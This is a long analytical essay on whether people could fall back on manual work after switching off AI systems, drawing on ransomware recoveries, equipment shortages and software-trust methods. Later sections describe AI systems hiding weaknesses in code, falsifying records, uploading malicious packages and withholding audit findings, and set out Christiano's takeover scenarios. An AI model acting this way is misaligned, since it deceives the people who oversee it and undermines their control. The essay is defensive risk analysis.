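| Ukrainian power companies | No power for 225,000 customers | Field crews | Six hours without power, then over two months of manual switching |
| Hydro's extrusion division | About half of normal capacity | Plant workers, sales staff, pensioners | Still at 85–90% after three and a half weeks |
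| American hospitals | 17–24% fewer patients, more deaths | Doctors and nurses on duty | Three to eight weeks |
| Asahi | Sales down 10–40% in October | Office and sales staff | Over four months |
| Brussels Airport | About 10% of flights cancelled | Check-in and boarding staff | Ten days |

These cases give plenty of reason for optimism, because people found good solutions within days even though almost nobody had planned the details. Hydro had to pay 5,000 employees in Brazil two days after the attack, while banks were refusing to exchange data with it. Jo De Vliegher, the chief information officer, copied the previous month's payroll and removed the people who had left. He estimated that the result was about 90 per cent accurate. When Magnor lost the program that ran its production line, a colleague at a similar plant in Denmark mailed a copy on a flash drive, and Magnor's electrician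 got the Danish-language program working.

RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that machines are in some ways more fragile than people because they cannot improvise. This is truer of the automation in a substation than of today's AI agents, but improvisation fairly describes what people added in these cases.

A rough service was often enough. Hydro's payroll did not have to be perfect that week because the company could correct mistakes later. Asahi could drop most of its products and keep most of its beer sales. An organisation that knows which tenth of its work matters most needs far less manual capacity than one that tries to do everything, so the premise that enough people can still do the work is easier to meet than it first appears. Hospitals have less room to cut back because they cannot drop patients they have already admitted.

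People also shut systems down quickly. The worker in Hungary cut off a multinational company's network in the middle of the night, and the Ukrainian companies disconnected their own control systems. This is only weak evidence against the worry that dependence makes people hesitate, because the attackers had already done visible damage and keeping the systems running was no longer worth much. An AI system that still appears to be doing its job is harder to give up.

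The published cases may also make manual work look more successful than the full record would, because companies that recover have reason to tell the story and those that go bankrupt seldom do. At the worst point, some Hydro executives feared that the backlog of orders would ruin the company. De Vliegher said it survived because employees worked overtime and weekends and changed jobs without complaint, and that such an attack would be lethal to a company whose staff were unwilling to do this.

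### Help from outside, and how much there was

Each of these organisations could draw on others that still worked. Hydro's customers sent their orders again, its Danish plant had escaped the attack, and shops still sold printers. Its employees could phone and text each other, and the company made its first public announcement on Facebook. The California hospitals had neighbours with working computers. If every brewer in Japan had lost its ordering system in the same week, Kirin could not have made up for Asahi's shortfall. Many organisations can lose their systems at once, as happened in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day.

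Manual work also becomes harder as the area grows. Suppose one crew can drive to three substations and close the breakers in six hours. In that time, 17 crews can cover about 50 substations, roughly as many as the Ukrainian companies lost. They would need about two and a half days for 500. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that some manual control is easier to keep up in one small region than across several states.

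### Older methods and the people who knew them

Two of the recoveries depended on equipment or people from before the work was computerised. The Ukrainian substations had kept their manual controls, and Hydro could call on pensioners who knew the paper system. Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the American electricity company Southern Company, said the industry could be run by hand and added, "We used to do it." His remark is reassuring only while those people and that equipment are still available.

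Michael Assante, a security specialist who also worked on the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, argued with two colleagues for putting more people and simple, non-programmable controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. One of the three recalled an operator, "Fred", who slept at the substation and changed settings when asked. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, thought that going back to manual methods at the expense of better defences was a step backward. Both views may be right, since a company needs good defences to keep intruders out and manual controls to fall back on if those defences fail.

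### Conventional systems were at fault

The computers in these cases mostly stored, sent and displayed information, and people did the thinking. Hydro's workers ran the presses every day and needed only to learn which die to use. Asahi's sales staff already knew their customers. An organisation that gives up an AI system may have to take back work that needs judgement, such as forecasting demand or deciding which patient to see first. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots had kept their hand-flying skills far better than their ability to work out where they were, which suggests that judgement would be harder to recover. The table is therefore better evidence about losing a system that keeps records than about losing one that plans.

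Ransomware also displays a note on the screen, so everybody knows that the files are useless. But in the invented hospital, the AI system altered the stock records so that the totals agreed, and staff who went back to paper might have copied the false figures.

The Ukrainian attack is the closest example here of an opponent resisting recovery, because the intruders planned for the companies' response. But seven months later Sobczak and Behr knew of no further blackouts caused by hackers, so the crews had been able to work undisturbed. In December 2016, a second cyberattack cut off power to part of Kyiv. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Few of the manual fallbacks described here had to cope with that for more than an evening. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) tells organisations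 to plan for an AI shutdown, but a plan that only copied Hydro's would not cover a system that actively interferes with recovery.

### Which limits retirement will tighten

The retirement of experienced staff will hardly affect some of these fallbacks. Writing down a beer order or checking a passport against a printed list takes an afternoon to learn, so Asahi and the airports could probably do the same again in twenty years. They would need customer and passenger lists that were still available after the system failed, and customers who could still order from a person.

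Fallbacks that relied on experience are more at risk. Most of Hydro's 2019 volunteers will be too old to help with another attack in the 2030s, and the people who retire then will have worked with computers for most of their careers. A power company loses its manual fallback at a substation as soon as it replaces the hand-operated controls, however many experienced crews it has. The generational change is well under way in American hospitals, where a nurse who qualified at 22 in the year of the electronic records law is now 39.

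Hydro's pensioners remembered how to do the work manually. Where AI has taken over work only in the last few years, most of the people who remember how to do it are still employed, and an organisation could ask them now to write down how they did it.

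## Would there be enough spare, uncompromised equipment?

Hydro's plant in Pennsylvania could print its orders because it had old computers in storage and a nearby shop had printers to sell. The fourth premise is that people could find enough equipment like this after a switch-off, and that nobody would have tampered with it. Stopping an AI system doesn't itself damage hardware. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers had no reason to replace their computers. People need replacement equipment if the system or an attacker has already damaged or tampered with the machines, or if the owner got rid of the manual controls years ago.

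### Why a machine may need replacing

Software can physically damage the machinery it controls, for example by running a pump dry or overloading a motor until it burns out. It can also make an intact machine impossible to trust by altering its firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A computer's firmware usually sits on its own chip and runs before the operating system starts. Wiping the disk and reinstalling everything doesn't change that chip, so altered firmware could infect the new installation the next time the computer starts. Hard drives and network cards have firmware too.

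A technician who has a copy of the firmware known to be good can often rewrite a firmware chip with a tool that connects directly to it. If that took half an hour per machine, one technician would need more than 12 working weeks for a hospital's thousand computers, and many hospitals would rather buy new ones. Corrupted firmware can also stop a device from working at all, as it did in the Ukrainian substations.

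An organisation can lack the equipment it needs even when nothing is broken. If the hospital in the earlier example had replaced its keyed drug cabinet with one that opens only on a computer's command, it would need a locksmith or a new cabinet before its nurses could go back to working by hand.

How much an organisation must replace depends on the type of equipment. An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, motors or breakers. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity so power can travel long distances at high voltage and enter buildings at low voltage.

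| What happened | Office computer | Industrial controller | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stopped, devices intact | Usable at once | Usable at once | Unaffected |
| Data wiped | Reinstall, or fit a new drive | Reload the plant's own program | Unaffected |
| Firmware doubtful | Rewrite the chips or replace the computer | Usually replace | Transformer sound, but its protective devices doubtful |
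| Physical damage | Buy another from stock | Buy a matching model and rewire | Repair it, find a spare or wait for a new one |

### Saudi Aramco buys 50,000 hard drives

On the morning of 15 August 2012, most employees of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, were on holiday for Ramadan. The few at work saw their screens flicker and their files disappear. A program called Shamoon was replacing the data on the hard drives with an image, according to *Shamoon (2012)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The computers could not restart afterwards. CFR's *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* reports that US intelligence sources blamed Iran.

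CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), the fullest account, puts the damage at 35,000 computers within hours. It relies on Chris Kubecka, a consultant Aramco hired after the attack to help secure its offices abroad, and Aramco did not respond when asked to confirm it. Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012) gives the company's own figure at the time as about 30,000. Darknet Diaries, a podcast that interviewed Kubecka, says Aramco had just over 40,000 computers worldwide, so it lost most of them by either figure.

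Aramco's technicians pulled cables out of servers around the world and disconnected every office from the internet. Oil production held steady at 9.5 million barrels a day because it ran on separate networks. The rest of the company went back to typewriters, fax machines and internal mail. Aramco turned away the tanker trucks that supply oil within Saudi Arabia because it could not take payment from them. After 17 days, it began giving them oil for free.

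To replace the drives, Aramco flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 hard drives and paid extra to go ahead of other customers. A wiped drive normally works again once somebody reinstalls the software, so Aramco probably bought new ones to save time and to avoid relying on drives it no longer trusted. It could apparently keep the rest of each computer, but new drives would not have been enough if it had also doubted the firmware on the main circuit boards.

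Accounts of the recovery time differ. Aramco said on 27 August, 12 days after the attack, that it had restored its main internal network. Kubecka says the company took five months to bring its system back. Both may be right, since the main network could have been working while employees' own computers were still blank. The free oil suggests that Aramco could not take payments at the start of September. A smaller Saudi company, Tasnee, lost its hard drives within minutes in January 2017, and Security Magazine reports that its recovery also took months. Fitting new drives seems to be only a small part of recovery.

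Kubecka told CNNMoney that Aramco's purchase temporarily halted supplies to everyone else, and that for months all buyers of computers or hard drives paid slightly more. This is hard to believe. Manufacturers shipped 68.2 million PCs in the second quarter of 2026 (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026, *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow*), or about 750,000 a day. At one drive per PC, Aramco's 50,000 drives would cover less than two hours of shipments, and PC sales were higher in 2012. Floods in Thailand had already reduced the supply of drives and are a likelier reason for the higher prices.

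So another large company could probably do what Aramco did, but a whole economy could not, because Aramco paid to be supplied before other buyers and this didn't make the factories any faster. Suppose a compromise ruined 200 million computers in many countries. At the mid-2026 rate, the world's factories would need almost nine months to replace them, even if nobody else bought a PC. If every company offered a premium, the average wait would stay much the same.

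### Computers in a memory shortage

Computers are easy to replace in small numbers because manufacturers make a few standard designs in huge quantities and shops keep them in stock. Supply is tighter than usual now, though. In June, the market research firm IDC (2026) forecast that a shortage of memory chips would cut PC shipments by 11.3 per cent over the year and by 20 per cent in the last quarter of the year. *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 76.4 million PCs in the last quarter of 2025, so a 20 per cent fall would mean about 61 million this quarter. IDC expected no real relief before the end of 2027, then moved that to early 2028 in a July release carried by I-Connect007.

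ITPro's *The memory shortage is hitting PC sales hard* attributes the shortage partly to the rise of AI. The AI industry is therefore making computers scarcer, and it could also create an urgent need for spare ones. If people abandoned AI altogether, though, its demand for memory would collapse, and chip makers could eventually shift more of their output back to ordinary computers.

Manufacturers also make industrial controllers in volume, but a replacement has to fit the plant's wiring and run a program written for that plant. A water company with a dozen spare controllers of the right model and a copy of the program could be running again in a day. If the spares were a different model, its engineers might have to rewrite the program and test it on live pumps.

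### Transformers and the queue for them

An AI shutdown would not damage a transformer, which is mostly copper wire around a steel core, but a hostile system that controls the equipment around it could. Protective relays disconnect a transformer when the current gets too high, and if they are disabled, a fault could burn it out.

A utility that loses a large transformer usually cannot buy a replacement off the shelf. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says some utilities don't keep spares because a large transformer can cost $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of dollars to move.

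Estimates of the wait vary a good deal:

- Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives an average of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, and 143 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid.
- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest.
- The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in a survey of companies that large units could take up to four years.
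- MRO's *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, from the body that oversees grid reliability in part of central North America, says large substation transformers took more than five years in 2024, and that some critical components take seven or more.

Some of these sources give average waits and others give the longest, but two to three years is a reasonable estimate of the wait for a large transformer ordered now. No city could go without power for that long, so after serious damage a utility would depend on spares, repairs and rerouting power through its remaining transformers.

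Transformer designs differ so much that one stored in a national reserve may not fit the place that needs it. Officials and industry representatives also told GAO that government purchases for a stockpile could make other buyers wait longer. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Department of Energy draw up plans, with dates, to ease the supply problems and to help smaller utilities share spares. Both recommendations were still open in May 2026. By then the department was studying common designs and building a website to help utilities find substitutes, but it had set no date for either plan.

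### How much of the wait is due to data centres

Data centres need transformers too, and their developers can pay well. MRO calls data centres the main reason for the unprecedented competition for equipment. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) takes its headline figure from Hubbell, a supplier. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (IEA, 2026) reports that supplies of transformers, advanced chips and computer components had tightened over the past year.

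But the queue was growing before the AI boom. According to the IEA, average waits for large transformers have almost doubled since 2021, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Utilities were already replacing old equipment and connecting new wind and solar farms. Wood Mackenzie's average wait for power transformers fell by 10 weeks in the spring of 2025, when data centre construction was booming. Peter Ferrell of the US electrical manufacturers' association told Utility Dive that waits had "plateaued", though data centres could lengthen them again. Data centres have probably kept a long queue from shrinking, and they may lengthen it a lot over the next few years.

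*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) modelled those years for the United States, comparing the equipment the country would need with the copper, steel and other materials available to make it. Transformer supply kept up with demand until 2029. In 2030, it fell 14.5 per cent short if electricity use grew quickly, and 25 per cent short if a trade disruption also cut materials from less predictable countries by 70 per cent. With moderate growth, transformers did not run short. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall across all grid equipment.

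The model uses materials as a stand-in for factory output, because manufacturers keep much of their production data private. It also assumes that scarce materials go to grid transformers first, which partly explains why they run short so late. Dvorkin told Tuddenham that in the real market, transformers would go first to whoever paid the highest premium, and Trapnell (2026) quotes him in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* as saying that utilities have to outbid data centre developers. Small utilities could therefore fare worse than the model suggests. The model also covers only growth and ageing, so any transformers lost in an attack would add to the shortfall.

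Rystad expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, a measure of a transformer's capacity) of new factory capacity in 2026, with the United States adding more than any other country. The 14.5 per cent gap in the model is about 107 GVA, but more factories alone would not close it, because copper runs out first in the model. Yao and Dvorkin also tested dynamic rating, which lets a transformer carry more power when conditions allow. It cut the gap to 5 per cent, but it relies on sensors and software that a utility might not trust after a compromise.

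### Using what people already have

An optimist can answer that hardly anybody would need to buy new equipment. If people stop an AI system that has tampered with nothing, every laptop and controller still works. Even after an ordinary break-in, staff can wipe most computers and use them again. About 70 million PCs ship each quarter, so if each lasts five years, roughly 1.4 billion are in use. The 200 million ruined computers in the earlier example would be one in seven of those.

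An organisation also needs far fewer machines in an emergency than it normally uses. If a hospital with a thousand computers could do its essential work on a hundred, it could lose 90 per cent of them and still cope, provided staff knew which ones were safe to use. Staff could also bring laptops from home. The variety of home computers helps because altered firmware has to suit the model it runs on, so an attack written for the hospital's standard PC might not work on a nurse's old laptop. This makes such an attack harder but not impossible, since a capable AI system could write versions for many computer models.

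For computers, this reply is convincing as long as the firmware is sound. If the firmware is in doubt everywhere, having more machines means more firmware to rewrite. Rewriting it on 200 million computers, at half an hour each, would take 50,000 technicians a year. That is possible, and it might be quicker than waiting for new computers, but only if the technicians have tools and firmware copies they can trust.

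Home computers are much less useful for specialised controls than for tasks such as keeping a nurse roster. They could not replace the ruined devices that linked Ukraine's control rooms to its substations. If people abandoned AI, data centres would have idle transformers, and some might suit a nearby substation. However, most transformers are custom-built, and those in the data centres Yao and Dvorkin describe have a different design, with about four times as much copper for the same capacity.

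The optimist also assumes that factories keep running. Aramco could buy its drives because the attack had not affected their manufacturers. If the compromise had reached the controllers in those factories, the manufacturers would have needed spare parts themselves before they could sell any. Transformers have a particularly fragile supply chain. A single American mill makes the special steel for their cores, according to Tuddenham, and Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply about 80 per cent of US power transformers in 2025. Manufacturers could not quickly build new plants to replace stopped ones. In *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (pv magazine, 2026), a Hitachi Energy executive said that the machines in a transformer factory can themselves take two to four years to obtain.

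## Could the software used to rebuild be trusted?

A wiped or newly bought computer needs software to be useful, and after a break-in that software has to come from a source the intruder did not reach. In June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk had to find such a source for almost its entire network.

Maersk's office in Odessa used a tax program called M.E.Doc, as did about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses. Attackers broke into the company that made it and hid malware, known as NotPetya, in an official update. The US government later blamed the Russian military. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Maersk installed the update on 22 June, and on 27 June the malware spread through its worldwide network in seven minutes. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019) reports that it destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers.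 Microsoft worked out the decryption key for one computer, but Darknet Diaries says this took 22,000 hours of computing. At that rate, 49,000 computers would have needed over a billion hours.

Maersk found backups for most of its individual servers but not for its domain controllers, about 150 servers that held the list of users and permissions for the whole network. Each controller copied its data to the others, so the company could easily recover from losing one, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that staff phoned offices around the world until they found an intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware could reach it. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

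Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology at the time, says the surviving controller was in Lagos (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*, 2025). So does Andrew Powell, who became the company's head of security a year later (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, 2019). The handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. All the accounts agree that a power cut saved the data.

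ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three months according to Banks.

Maersk's quick recovery depended on a clean copy that survived by luck. It would probably have recovered anyway, since Banks estimates that the drive saved up to four weeks. Backups of its non-Windows systems had also survived, although their index was on an infected server. Staff set up the PCs from a new, clean installation, which Maersk distributed over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte. Maersk could get Windows from other companies, but nobody else had a list of its users and permissions.

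Maersk could also tell fairly easily that the drive was clean, because NotPetya wrecked the machines it infected and this one still worked. If an intruder had quietly altered the permissions that spring, the controllers would have copied the change to one another, and the one in Africa would have had the altered permissions and still worked normally.

### Thompson's compiler

NotPetya arrived in an official update from a legitimate supplier, so buying software from a reputable company does not make it trustworthy. Reading the program's code looks like a better safeguard. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the form that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could defeat even a perfect reading of the source:

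1. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. The login program's source looked innocent, but anybody who read the compiler's source would have seen the trick.
2. He added another trick to the compiler. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it put both tricks into the new version.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both tricks from the source.

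After that, a reader would find nothing wrong in the source of either program. But every new compiler would still contain the tricks, because a corrupted compiler had built it. Even recompiling everything from source would have preserved Thompson's secret password. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson built this compiler and tried it on colleagues but never released it. Schneier (2006) says in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that the victims found nothing even when they inspected the binaries, because the compiler had also rigged the inspection tool. Cox published Thompson's code with a detailed explanation in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023).

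Attackers have since used simpler versions of the idea. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a 2015 case in which iPhone app developers unknowingly used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools. The counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, and the developers could not have found it in their own source code.

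### What each defence can establish

| Defence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backup | Nobody has changed the copy since staff disconnected it | Whether the copy was clean at that point |
| Reproducible build | The program matches its source code | Whether the source is safe, and whether every builder used the same corrupted compiler |
| Check with an independent compiler | The compiler matches its own source code | Whether that source is safe, and whether the two compilers share a corruption |
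| Building up from a tiny program | No older compiler has slipped anything in | Whether the source and the hardware are safe |

Offline backups are the simplest of these defences and would have spared Maersk its search. NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy backups it could reach over the network. "There is no such thing as online backup any more," Powell says in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, adding that companies must also make sure their offline backups work. Banks recommends disconnecting backups in a weekly rotation.

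A rotation protects against an attack that people notice quickly. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example keeps its last eight weekly copies and then discovers that its AI system began falsifying stock records ten weeks ago. All eight copies contain false records, so staff will have to count the stock on the shelves.

Reproducible builds let people check programs without trusting whoever supplied them. A build is reproducible if anybody who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Several organisations can build the same program separately and compare results. If an attacker has tampered with one organisation's build, its binary will differ from the others. Builds that nobody has tampered with often differ too, usually because the compiler has recorded the time or a folder name in the program. Developers have to remove these differences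 before a mismatch can be treated as evidence of tampering.

This check would miss Thompson's trick if everybody used the same corrupted compiler, because they would all get the same corrupted binary. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to catch it. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler whose binary differs from the suspect's, because the unrelated compiler translates code in its own way. But the new compiler should behave as an uncorrupted version of the suspect would, since it comes from the same source. The investigator then uses it to compile that source again. If the suspect is uncorrupted and was built from this source by an earlier copy of itself, the output will match the suspect's binary exactly. If the suspect contains a hidden trick, the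 output will differ because it lacks the trick.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the unrelated compiler in a compatible way, and the investigator can choose that compiler after the attack or even write a new one. A match shows only that the source accurately describes the compiler, so somebody still has to read the source.

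People can also avoid old compilers by starting with a program small enough to check by hand, using it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeating this until they have a full set of tools. Developers of the Guix operating system have reduced their starting program to 357 bytes, about the size of a few sentences of text. It still has to run on a processor and the core of an existing operating system, and Thompson warned that tricks at lower levels are harder to find.

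These methods work best together. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, points out that tools built up from a tiny program are an excellent independent check on other compilers, and that people can then use the verified compilers for reproducible builds.

### How much software people can already check

The best figures come from Debian, a free operating system widely used on servers. Its developers continually try to rebuild the programs it distributes and compare the results. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that in May 2026, on the type of processor found in most PCs, 95.6 per cent of packages in the current stable release passed, as did 97.2 per cent of those in the version under development. In the stable release, 803 packages failed. That month Debian also began blocking new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that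 stop being reproducible, although developers can ask for exceptions, according to *Re: bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026).

Only 82.7 per cent of the stable release's security updates passed. The group is small, with 15 failures, but security updates are the programs people would most want to install after an attack.

Debian's rebuilds deliberately use the same tools as the original build, so they would reproduce a backdoor like Thompson's. Relying on the rebuilds also means trusting whoever runs them. Levsen asked other people to set up independent rebuilding services so that users would not have to put all their trust in him.

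Checks also become harder to repeat as software ages. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method, summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from 2018 to 2026 that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They succeeded with 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those still matched the originals, so people could still verify only about 78 per cent of the total. Most failures occurred because other software the app needed was no longer available.

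All these figures are for free software with public source code. Outsiders cannot run the same check on commercial programs whose makers keep the source secret, and many hospitals and power companies rely on such programs. The figures are still reassuring for an organisation that can manage with basic tools. A hospital clerk could build rosters in a spreadsheet on a Debian computer, where outsiders have already checked nearly all the software, but the hospital's records system would be a much harder problem.

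### When AI has written the code

Thompson had to hide his trick in a binary because his colleagues might have read the source. An AI system that writes the source has less need to do this, because it could leave a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake, in code that nobody reads closely. A reproducible build would then give every customer an identical copy of the weakness, and Wheeler's check would still confirm that the program matched its source.

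A misaligned model could also plant harmful code in software that other people use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. Programmers routinely use packages from such repositories in their own products.

The obvious remedy, restoring a copy of the software from before the AI system arrived, gets less practical every month. Suppose a hospital's programmers rewrite 2 per cent of its code each week, chosen at random. After six months, 59 per cent of the old code is still in use. If AI doubles the pace of rewriting, only 35 per cent is. Staff who restore the old copy lose all the changes made since, including those that let the software exchange data with the wholesaler and the laboratory.

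Restoring an old copy also brings back its security holes. Before the attack, some of Maersk's servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. A hospital that restored a five-year-old system might remove one AI's hidden changes but leave itself open to other intruders. It would therefore need recent security fixes, some of which AI may have written.

People could instead keep the recent code and read it. Suppose the hospital's software has a million lines and a careful reviewer gets through 2,000 a day. Ten reviewers would need ten weeks. If AI systems were adding more than 100,000 lines a week, the reviewers couldn't catch up until the systems were switched off. But the reviewers also have to understand what they read, and programmers who have mostly approved an AI's work may have lost some of that skill.

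Help from outside might depend on AI as well. Banks had about 2,000 technology staff and brought in 10,000 more people from Deloitte and IBM. In a few years, a company in the same position might expect AI agents to do much of that work. If people had just switched off AI because they no longer trusted it, they would have to either make the repairs slowly without it or let it make them.

The checking tools may have the same weakness. If one model wrote the records system, the program that compares backups, and the program that scans code for tampering, a clean scan is weak evidence that the code is untampered. Thompson's colleagues had this problem when the compiler tampered with their inspection tool.

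### Using AI to check AI

AI also makes software much less work to check. A model can read a million lines of code overnight and try every suspicious path through a program. It could help developers find out why hundreds of Debian packages still fail to reproduce. If it can do ten weeks of reviewing in a day, an organisation may know more about its software than it did when people wrote all the code and rarely had time to read it.

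When an auditing model reports a weakness, a programmer can look at the line and confirm it, so even an untrusted model is useful for finding weaknesses. But if the model reports that nothing is wrong, people have to rely on its honesty and skill. If a model misses a planted weakness one time in ten, two models that make independent mistakes would both miss it one time in a hundred, but two copies of the same model might still both miss it about one time in ten.

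Using models from different companies helps only if they don't share the fault. When programmers checked GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building others, they got identical results on three operating systems. Wheeler welcomed this but said it added only limited confidence, because all three had used versions of GCC and shared many other components. Models from rival companies may also have learned from much of the same text and gone through similar training. A rival's model could therefore miss the same planted weakness, or detect it and withhold the finding.

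Machine-checked proofs rely much less on the AI's honesty. People write down precisely what a program must do, such as never letting a user see another patient's records. A model then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets this requirement, and a separate program checks every step. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a false step will fail the check. Wheeler similarly produced the proof in his dissertation with one program and double-checked it with another.

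The proof checker therefore has to be independent of the AI. Ideally it is small enough for people to read and built with a compiler they have verified in one of the ways described above. People also have to write the requirement themselves, or at least understand it, because a model could prove something true but useless. A proof about the hospital's ordering program would not reveal that somebody had typed false figures into the stock records.

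Proofs can also be checked after an organisation has given up AI. An AI system can spend months writing them while people still use it, but the checker is ordinary software. Staff could run it again after the switch-off, on a computer that had never been connected to the AI. An AI's verbal assurance that the code is safe cannot be checked this way. But somebody has to commission the proofs before the switch-off and store them offline with the source code and the checker.

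## Would recovery still work if many systems failed at once?

Most of the recoveries described so far depended on help from companies whose systems still worked, such as the factories that sold Aramco its hard drives. If thousands of organisations lost their AI systems in the same week, they would compete for that help, and many of the usual helpers would need it themselves.

Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that a correlated automation failure, his term for many systems failing or rebelling together, could be permanent. The argument has six steps:

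1. People hand more and more important work to AI systems, eventually including much of policing, government and war.
2. Some of the systems seek influence for themselves. Developers can't easily spot them, because doing the job well is also a good way to gain influence.
3. Small failures happen, such as an automated company that runs off with the money. People correct them, and may never get a medium-sized failure as a warning.
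4. Dependence grows until people could no longer recover if many systems failed together.
5. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well. They may gain more by holding power after a collapse than by continuing to please the people they work for.
6. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the collapse. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others into situations unlike their training, and those fail too. Frightened people add mistakes of their own.

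Christiano expected a crisis to set off the failure, because a recovery that is barely possible in a normal year may be impossible during a war. He doubted that people without AI could withstand such a failure unless they had made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on machines. But in the discussion that followed, he said his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

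In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) asked Christiano why people would find it hard to take the work back from AI systems. Christiano first answered that people might have no comparably efficient way to do the work. He added that by then AI systems might greatly outnumber people and be able to stop them.

### Would powerful AI systems want a collapse?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police each other and make a collapse less likely. He compared them to the world's political leaders. The world might not recover if they all launched coups on the same day, but that is unlikely because they have no way to coordinate or hold each other to the plan.

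Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might still be the faster or surer route to power, especially for systems that expected people to take their influence back. Dai also doubted that the systems would need much coordination. In early twentieth-century China, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without strong agreement among them. Ngo answered that systems as powerful as today's companies would find it difficult to cause a collapse while others opposed them, but systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily.

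In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) gave a fuller account of how systems might act together, describing two stable situations like those before and during a revolt. In the first, every system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it rebels. In the second, every system expects the others to join a rebellion, so it rebels too. The world could shift from the first to the second if a war made it harder for people to notice and correct problems, or if other systems took a few strange failures as a sign that people were losing control.

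This partly answers Ngo, because the systems would need only similar expectations, not a prior agreement. But a system with a lot to lose should wait until it is nearly sure that others will join. One that moves too early would warn people, who could then correct the problem while they still had the means.

Christiano also explained why those warnings might teach AI systems the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI system wrecks a server and its developers train it not to do that again. It may learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody can correct it afterwards. He did not know which was more likely, and he put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of per cent.

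### Which failures would be unrecoverable?

Ngo later became less confident in the argument because it was unclear which failures people could recover from. To prevent recovery, AI systems might have to control armies, or only basic infrastructure, and it was also unclear how well they would have to cooperate. Christiano had answered part of this in an exchange with the researcher Carl Shulman. He expected people to lose control before AI-run armies could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways for things to go wrong. That suggests that control of armies isn't necessary, but what would be enough is still unclear.

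In his February 2023 talk, Christiano said that only a certain class of AI systems would fail, not every electronic device. He thought "we'd probably be OK" if all systems trained with deep learning, the method behind today's models, had turned against people at that time. The talk took place about three months after ChatGPT came out, and organisations have given AI far more work since.

Two invented examples make the question more precise. Neither needs the AI systems to be hostile.

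### Example A: fifty firms and one pool of repair crews

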